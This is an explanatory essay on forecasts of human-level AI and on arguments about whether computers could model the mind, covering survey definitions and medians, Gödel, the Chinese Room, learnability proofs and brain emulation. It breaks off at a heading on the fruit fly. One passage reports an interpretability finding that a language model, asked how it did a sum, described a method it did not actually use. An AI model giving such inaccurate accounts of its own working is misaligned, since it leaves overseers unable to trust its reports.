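# Can the mind be modelled computationally within centuries, and could AI arrive within five years?

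## What is being forecast: a copy of the mind or a machine that can do what people do?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) predict when a machine will do people's intellectual work about as well as people do. Scientists have also long wanted a computer model of the human mind that reproduces how people think, not only what they can do. These two goals could be achieved at very different times and in either order, so a forecast for one can't be used for the other. Public discussion tends to conflate them.

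IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) illustrates the confusion. The engineering magazine's editors asked technologists and researchers when computers would be as capable as the brain. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber answered "Soon". The philosopher Nick Bostrom found "a small number of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions, and the psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could still take 20 to 50 years. The economist Robin Hanson gave a century or so if engineers manage whole brain emulation (running a computer model of a particular brain, based on measurements of it) and two to four centuries if they do not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said well over 100 years, and maybe many hundreds.

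These people answered several different questions. Kurzweil gave a date for what computers can do. Schmidhuber argued from the falling price of computing and expected that cheap hardware would soon have the raw power of a brain, but that does not guarantee software to match. Marcus gave a date for particular abilities, which were to read and to reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Ruchir Puri of IBM counted caring and empathy among the brain's essential traits and gave no date. Brooks changed the question to when computers or robots would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. A reader could accept Kurzweil's date for capability and Brooks's for consciousness without contradiction, although Brooks expected neither to come early.

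### Thinking as computation

The idea of a computer model of the mind usually rests on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Computation here means working through a problem one step at a time by fixed rules, with no ingenuity needed, a process the mathematician Alan Turing analysed in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, and that silicon chips, neurons or even pulleys and levers could carry out the same abstract computation. They need not hold that the mind can be programmed the way a laptop can.

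Supporters of the computational theory of mind disagree about which computations the mind performs. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) contrasts two versions of the theory. In the classical version, the mind combines sentence-like symbols according to their logical structure, while in the connectionist version, networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, learn by changing the connections between them. Other philosophers and scientists reject the whole approach.

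If computationalism is true, some program could reproduce human thinking, but we could not infer from this how long it would take to find that program. Forecasts of human-level AI do not depend on computationalism. Some philosophers object that a simulation of thinking might not be thinking, just as a computer simulation of the weather does not produce rain. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants a machine with a mind, but much less to anyone who wants a machine to do intellectual work, because a proof can be correct even if the machine that wrote it was not thinking.

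### Three levels, and one sum

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), gave a way of separating what a system does from how it does it. To understand any machine that processes information, he argued, one has to understand it at three levels:

- what the machine computes, and why that is the right thing to compute;
- the procedure it follows, meaning the way it represents its inputs and outputs and the algorithm (the step-by-step method) that turns one into the other;
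- the physical machinery that carries the procedure out.

His example was a cash register, which computes addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether shoppers split them into two piles and pay for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions are enough to define addition, and they hold however the register represents numbers. It could represent thirty-seven as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII. The choice affects the procedure, because arithmetic is easy in the first two notations and awkward in Roman numerals. The same procedure can also run on different machinery. A child who adds from right to left, carrying digits, may be following the same algorithm as the register, using a brain instead of wires and transistors.

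Two systems can also reach the same sum by different procedures. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which makes 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does such sums. Claude is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. One path inside the model estimates the size of the answer while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolchild's method. So neither the right answer nor the model's own account revealed the procedure. The tracing method itself captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

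Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Experiments on human perception convinced him and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They replaced the algorithm but kept their account of what the brain was computing.

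### Two goals that can come apart

A faithful model of the mind has to match people at the lower levels. It must at least follow the same procedure as people, so that it makes the same mistakes and has difficulty with the same problems. A whole brain emulation goes lower still and starts from the brain's machinery. Human-level AI has to match people only at the top level, and only loosely, because a machine that does the same work with fewer mistakes still qualifies.

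Claude can add numbers without using the procedure children learn in school. A machine could in principle do all the intellectual work people do without thinking the way they do. Such a machine would be human-level AI, but psychologists could learn little from it about how people think.

An accurate model of the mind might also be unable to do people's work. A program that reproduced how eight-year-olds subtract, including their mistakes, would be a faithful model of one skill, but it couldn't do a person's job. Even a complete emulation of an ordinary adult might run at a hundredth of normal speed on a very expensive computer, so it would be too expensive to employ even though it copied the mind.

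The two goals are still connected. An emulation that ran cheaply at full speed would be human-level AI, and Hanson forecast in 2017 that human-level machines would arrive sooner with emulation than without it. Capable AI might also speed up the study of the brain. But a machine can do what people do without anyone having copied a mind, and most well-known forecasts are about that capability.

### What counts as human-level

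In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser gave two reasons for forecasting what machines will do rather than how they will do it. The risks and benefits depend mostly on what machines can do, and capabilities are probably easier to predict than the particular technical solutions behind them. But a capability forecast needs a threshold, and he showed that setting one means choosing the share of occupations, the skill of the worker to match, the training allowed and the cost. Someone interested in jobs might choose 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the skill of a top-tenth worker at any price.

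Surveys have made these choices differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers and combines 1,714 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term this series of surveys has used since 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI stands for "human-level machine intelligence" and has a lower bar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and excludes physical work.

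| Definition | Share of work | Human to match or beat | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, HLMI | 95% of US occupations, after at most 6 months' training | the median paid worker | 10,000 times the human's |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | every task, by unaided machines | human workers | cheaper than the human |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, HLMI | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | the median person paid for the task in 2019 | none stated |
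| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | 5 times the human's |

AGI has no agreed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects a range of definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, without specifying what "most" covers. Another definition compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including memory and perception. Others are based on whether a system pursues complex goals independently, or on whether it can automate AI research. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses.

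The wording of the question can move the forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, but gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The dates differ this much even though the two milestones sound nearly equivalent, as it is hard to see which occupation would remain once machines could do every task.

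The researchers who ran the survey do not know why. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were only about what would be feasible. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

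Adoption should be forecast separately from capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

Narrower targets tend to come with earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes dates for milestones inside AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company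 with that system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could meet that definition and still be unable to wire a house, which HLMI would require.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates.

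### Reading a median forecast

A forecaster who says "2051" usually means that she sees a 50% chance of the machine appearing by then. That date is the median of her probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many possible dates.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 25% chance that present methods are enough to reach human-level AI. If they are, she puts the chance of success at 80% by the end of 2031 and 100% by the end of 2036. If they are not, she thinks the field needs a discovery nobody can yet describe, and she considers arrival equally likely in each of the sixty years from 2032 to 2091. Her overall chance of human-level AI within five years is therefore 80% of 25%, or 20%. For later dates, she adds the weighted probabilities from the two cases.

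| By the end of | Chance that human-level AI exists |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% |
| 2041 | about 38% |
| 2051 | 50% |
| 2083 | 90% |

A one-in-five chance of AI within five years is consistent with a median forecast of 2051, 25 years away. Another forecaster could have the same median but give the next five years only a 1% chance, because she is confident that the work will take about 25 years. Anyone planning for 2031 would want to know which forecaster to believe.

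If the yearly chance stayed the same, the first forecaster's 20% in five years would put the median at about 2042. Her median is later because she expects the yearly chance to fall. If present methods have not succeeded by 2036, she will conclude that they won't.

A group forecast also depends on how individual answers are combined. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of dates and probabilities from each person, fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The group's 50% date is the year when the average reaches 50%, and it can differ from the middle person's 50% date. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 30% and 25%, the average is 50%, but two of the three have 50% dates later than 2047.

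The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some of the HLMI group for the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the rest for its probability within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

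Some median dates are also conditional. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which passes 50% only in the later 2050s.

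## Is the mind something a computer could model at all?

A forecast of centuries or of five years can be right only if the task is possible for a computer. Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have argued, on quite different grounds, that no computer could ever model a mind. Some of their arguments, even if correct, would rule out a faithful model of the mind but not a machine that does people's work.

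### The argument from physics

The usual case for thinking that a computer could model a mind runs as follows:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its activity produces a person's behaviour.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as we need.
3. So a computer can simulate a brain accurately enough to reproduce how it produces the person's behaviour.

Most scientists, and most of the critics discussed below, accept that the brain produces behaviour by itself, though people who believe that an immaterial soul moves the body will reject this. The premise about simulation is more doubtful. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal quantum computer can simulate every finite physical system. (An ordinary computer can do whatever a quantum computer does, though sometimes far more slowly.) The principle fits what physicists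 have simulated so far, but nobody has proved it. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards had found a counterexample of sorts. They showed that, under the standard wave equation, a wave can start in a state that a computer can describe to any accuracy and develop into one that no computer can calculate. Their starting state is contrived, and nobody has found anything like it in a brain.

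The physics of neurons is mostly electricity and chemistry at body temperature, which physicists understand well. The premise is therefore probably true of brains, even if it fails somewhere else in nature. However, the argument sets no limit on how much computing power the simulation would need, and would still hold if it took a computer the size of the Moon.

Even an accurate simulation of a particular person's brain would not predict what that person will do, because small differences between the two would grow and they would soon be thinking different thoughts. Random molecular motion makes a real brain diverge in the same way. If a person could be restarted twice from the same state, they would probably not say the same things each time. A simulation therefore only needs to do what the person might well have done.

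### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic proves that minds are not machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, concerns formal systems: sets of axioms and rules that a machine can apply mechanically. Take any formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. A consistent system cannot prove this statement, so the statement is true. Lucas's argument then goes like this:

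1. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish. Its program then amounts to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement.
3. The mathematician can see that the statement is true.
4. So she can establish something the machine cannot, and the machine did not match her after all.

The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel proved only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To know that the statement is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. That system is a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning, which might run to millions of lines. Good mathematicians have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until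 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to arguments from Gödel's theorem in 1960.

Lucas answered that people are consistent in the way that matters, because they contradict themselves by accident and correct the mistake when they notice it. An inconsistent formal system, by contrast, can prove anything, including that 1 equals 2. But a programmer can also write a program that makes conjectures, detects contradictions and withdraws what led to them. Gödel's theorem is about what a consistent system can prove, so it does not limit what a fallible program can get right. Turing had already made much the same point in 1947, when he said that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

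Penrose's later version tries to avoid the problem by having the mathematician suppose she is a particular machine and reason from that. This requires her to know that her methods never lead to falsehoods. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. This leaves Paul Benacerraf's more modest conclusion from 1967, that perhaps we are machines but cannot establish which ones. That might keep a mathematician from verifying a model of her own mind, but it would not prevent anyone from building one.

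Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but not the kind that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can carry out. Penrose proposes that the missing ingredient is physics from a future theory of quantum gravity, acting inside neurons. If he were right, the premise that computers can simulate any physical system would be false of brains. But the argument from Gödel gives little reason to expect such physics, and no experiment has shown neurons computing something that a computer cannot.

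### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle asked in 1980 whether a machine that behaved exactly like a person would understand anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. Searle knows no Chinese, but the rulebook tells him which symbols to write in reply, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he still does not understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either.

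Many critics have answered that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole room, including the rulebook and notes, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though no single neuron in her head does. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still would not understand a word. His critics think this assumes what he is trying to prove, because his brain might support a second understanding that he is unaware of. The picture of a man with a book also makes the process look simpler than it would be. A large language model can perform hundreds of billions of arithmetic operations for each word it writes, so a man doing one a second would need thousands of years per word. Intuitions about what such a system would understand are hard to trust.

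Searle applied the argument to brain simulations as well. He imagined a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man in the room runs it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. Searle held that there would still be no understanding, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and lack its power to cause mental states. He thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, just as stomachs digest food.

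Searle's Chinese room argument sets no limit on how a computer could behave, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's replies are perfect. Even if he was right that the room understands nothing, it could still do useful work such as translation. He also accepted that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain.

### Too complex for mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go much further and argue that no machine will ever match even a crow's general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They know that readers compare them with Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, and reply that their own case rests on mathematics. It has these steps:

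1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with present technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what is mathematically impossible. When they call human-level AI impossible, they mean mainly the last of these, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone can use those laws to calculate what it will do, so they reject the simulation premise of the argument from physics.

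They base the claim about complex systems on how such systems behave over time. Averaging over many moments or places loses information that matters, and the next state depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, so past data do not determine what comes next. Their main example is conversation. Every dialogue has its own setting and purposes, so they think there is no stable body of examples from which a machine could learn to converse.

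William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, wrote a detailed reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that the book shows at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith review the known types of model and find that none fits, but to conclude that the task is impossible for ever, they would also have to show that no other type could exist. They respond that any new mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than Newton's and Leibniz's calculus, and that nobody has proposed anything of the sort. This is a reason for pessimism but not a proof. Rapaport also found that the textbook on complex systems they rely on most disagrees with them, since it describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

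A second objection concerns the standard of accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a self-driving car with something like a mathematical proof of its reliability. Rapaport answers that people drive without any such guarantee, and that a car with fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough. People also hold conversations without being able to predict them. Meteorologists' models produce realistic weather, even though meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day three months ahead. Similarly, a model of a brain can be faithful without predicting the particular thoughts that the original brain will have.

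The premise that only an emulation would do is the easiest to reject. Rapaport uses "simulation" for getting the same results by any method and "emulation" for getting them by the same method. He says that most AI researchers need only simulation, and that a machine only has to fall within the range of human ability. Language models have since strengthened his case. They hold long, fluent conversations on almost any subject and take thousands of earlier words into account when choosing the next, yet their developers did not start from a predictive model of a brain. This undermines the claim that training data for conversation could not exist, though it does not show that a machine can do all of people's intellectual work.

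### A proof about learning from data

The most precise argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, who accept that thinking is computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they offer a proof that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

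Her data are pairs of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b*, which she draws at random from a distribution *D*. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of the strings that describe situations. For each situation, some set of behaviours *B<sub>s</sub>*, out of all possible behaviours *B*, counts as human-like. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit *K*, for which

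Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of pure guessing. If 4 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 4% of the time, and the program has to beat 4% by the margin ε(*n*). That margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's chance of finding such a program may shrink in the same way, so she need not succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the bar this low so that failure to clear it would have implications for harder, real-world versions of the task.

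Their proof connects this task to another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide, using samples from a distribution, whether a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, the answer would be "perfect"; otherwise it would be "chance". So a fast method for her task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

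Hirahara had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling these cases apart is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as with a completed sudoku. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so the conclusion needs the assumption that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even if it makes random choices and occasionally errs (written NP ⊄ BPP). Most complexity theorists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. It would be false if P equalled NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

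#### The refuted hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer program has checked. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the result that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*, where 3-SAT is the standard NP problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables meets a list of short conditions. P versus NP remains open despite the refutation.

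The theorem about Dr Ingenia still holds because it does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial. For example, an algorithm that takes 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 10,000 variables, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

The refutation does bear on the claim by van Rooij and colleagues that scaling up to human-level situations would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Their theorem, with its assumption, implies only that the resources needed grow faster than any polynomial, not how much is needed for a problem of a particular size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common way to get from "not polynomial" to an estimate of the number of steps. Anyone who wants such an estimate now needs a different assumption.

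#### Does the theorem apply to people?

The more serious objections concern the distribution *D*. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* describes what people do in various situations in the informal argument, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms. It does not show that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

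Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, although a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A general problem can be hard even when many particular cases are easy, and human behaviour has much structure that a learning method might exploit, such as the fact that chess players nearly always make legal moves.

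A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones designed to be unlearnable. For example, someone who encrypts messages with a secret key produces behaviour that no outsider can learn to predict. Guerzhoy answers that predicting such messages without the key is not a natural or interesting problem, because anyone can make learning impossible if they may choose which data to leave out. Learning may become much easier if the data include the person's written working. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he thinks that proving it unlearnable would first require an exact definition of "human-like".

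Hirahara's paper suggests a further difficulty. In the perfectly predictable cases he constructs, the answer depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain digits are 1. Gaussian elimination, the method students use to solve simultaneous equations, quickly finds a rule of this type that fits the samples. It is hard to decide whether a sufficiently short program could do the same. The obstacle in these cases is the limit *K* on the program's length, but van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr Ingenia to buy more memory. With enough of it, she could make perfect predictions in the cases that support the theorem. Cryptography gives good reasons to think that some other distributions stay hard at any program length, but that would need a different proof.

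In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either the usual complexity assumptions are wrong or what happened on Earth was exponentially unlikely. This is an argument against the broad claim, in the abstract of van Rooij and colleagues' paper, that creating human-like cognition is intractable. It has less force against their theorem, because evolution did not work from a table of situations and human responses.

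### What each argument would rule out

The table sets the objections aside and gives the consequences each argument would have if it were sound.

| Argument | For a faithful model | For human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical simulation | Possible in principle, at unknown cost | Possible in principle, by running the model |
| Lucas and Penrose | Impossible on any ordinary computer | Some mathematical insight stays out of reach; most intellectual work does not |
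| Searle | A program could copy the brain's procedure and behaviour, but would not understand anything | No limit |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Impossible on any computer | Impossible only if emulating the brain is the one way to get there |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Nobody could feasibly learn one from behaviour alone; a model built from measurements of a brain would escape the theorem | Nobody could feasibly train a machine to respond as people do across the board; a machine that did the work in its own way might escape |

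None of these arguments supports a forecast of centuries. The arguments of Lucas, Penrose, and Landgrebe and Smith imply "never", at least for the computers we know how to build, and Searle's has no bearing on dates. Only van Rooij and colleagues mention a period, "the next few decades or so". Anyone who thinks a computer model of the mind is possible but centuries away needs other reasons, such as how much there is to measure in a brain and how little of it scientists understand.

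## How close is anyone to a working copy of a brain?

Whole brain emulation, the most literal way to model a mind faithfully, means measuring a brain's neurons and connections, then running them on a computer. Nobody has done this convincingly for any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. Neuroscientists have complete wiring maps for the worm and the fruit fly, partial recordings of their activity, and models that reproduce a few of their behaviours. In mice and humans, the largest detailed maps cover about a cubic millimetre of brain.

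*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation much as Rapaport does. A simulation only has to match results, while an emulation also has to match the method. Emulating a brain therefore means reproducing the internal causes of its behaviour at some chosen level of physical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

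In the later web edition of the report, Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation, though a model that meets them could still be a bad copy. The model must include at least 95% of the neurons (90% in the first edition), connect them according to an accurate map, distinguish between types of cell, and run at the speed at which neurons fire.

### From a living brain to a running model

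Researchers first have to record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because mapping the wiring destroys the brain. The rest of the work has five steps:

1. **Preserve and scan.** Researchers fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, they swell the tissue up to twenty times so that an ordinary light microscope can show the connections.
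2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from image to image. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to proofread the result, which is the connectome.
3. **Infer what each connection does.** A connectome shows where neurons meet. Researchers need other measurements, or guesses, to say how strong each connection is and how fast it acts.
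4. **Run the model.** A computer calculates how activity spreads through the network.
5. **Check it.** Researchers compare the model with recordings they did not use to build it. They also connect it to a virtual body to see whether it behaves like the animal, and test whether switching neurons on or off has the same effects as in the real brain.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the simple type of model neuron that most connectome simulations start from. In its basic form, the voltage *V<sub>i</sub>* of neuron *i* follows the equation

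τ d*V<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V<sub>i</sub>* + *g* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>*.

Here *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses (points of connection) from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if neuron *j* inhibits others. *s<sub>j</sub>* is how much neuron *j* has fired recently. The constant *g* converts synapse counts into voltage, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value *V*<sub>rest</sub>. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Of these quantities, the connectome supplies only the synapse counts.

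### Why the wiring does not settle the behaviour

Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from a neighbour that excites it and five from a neighbour that inhibits it. If all the synapses are equally strong, excitation outweighs inhibition and the neuron may fire. If the inhibitory synapses are three times as strong as the excitatory ones, inhibition outweighs excitation and the neuron stays silent. Two brains with identical wiring maps could therefore respond to the same event in opposite ways.

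Neurons also affect one another without synapses, by releasing chemicals that spread through the tissue. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in a worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Because of these chemicals, signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 such messengers, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them. Hunger, arousal and recent experience also change how an animal responds, and learning changes the connections between neurons.

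### How far each animal has got

The figures in the table come from the 2025 report, from an essay by its project lead, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), and from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle where one of the report's authors works.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all; about ten maps | about half the neurons | 136 neurons steering a virtual body |
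| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | about 80% of the brain | mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | all | tens of thousands of neurons | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | about a million neurons | a column of visual cortex, 230,000 neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007%, mostly not proofread | tiny samples, from patients | all 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

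The human model shows why the number of neurons is a poor measure of progress. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran 120 times slower than a brain. The researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain.

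#### The worm

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. They traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not do the job. Forty years later, there is still no convincing emulation of the worm. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a blog post, includes a joke that every five years a full simulation is due within the next decade, and lists attempts from about 1997, 1998, 2004 and the early 2010s.

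The main gap is data on neuron activity. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width each second and its body bends into loops, so software loses track of the cells. Schons reports that the best recordings capture half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in a freely moving one. In one of the larger data sets, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 worms for 16 minutes per worm, taking fewer than two readings a second. Researchers can pool data from many worms, but 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another.

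The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 neurons connected to a virtual body with 96 muscles. It zigzags through simulated fluid towards a chemical that attracts worms, but unlike real worms, it cannot learn. Simeon and colleagues (2024) ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the error keeps falling with more data as it has so far, predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

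The worm may be harder to emulate than its size suggests. Many of its neurons use graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in other animals, and it depends unusually heavily on chemicals released outside synapses. The field is also small, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The failure therefore shows that most of the work can remain even after the wiring is known, but it doesn't show that brains can't be copied.

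#### The fly

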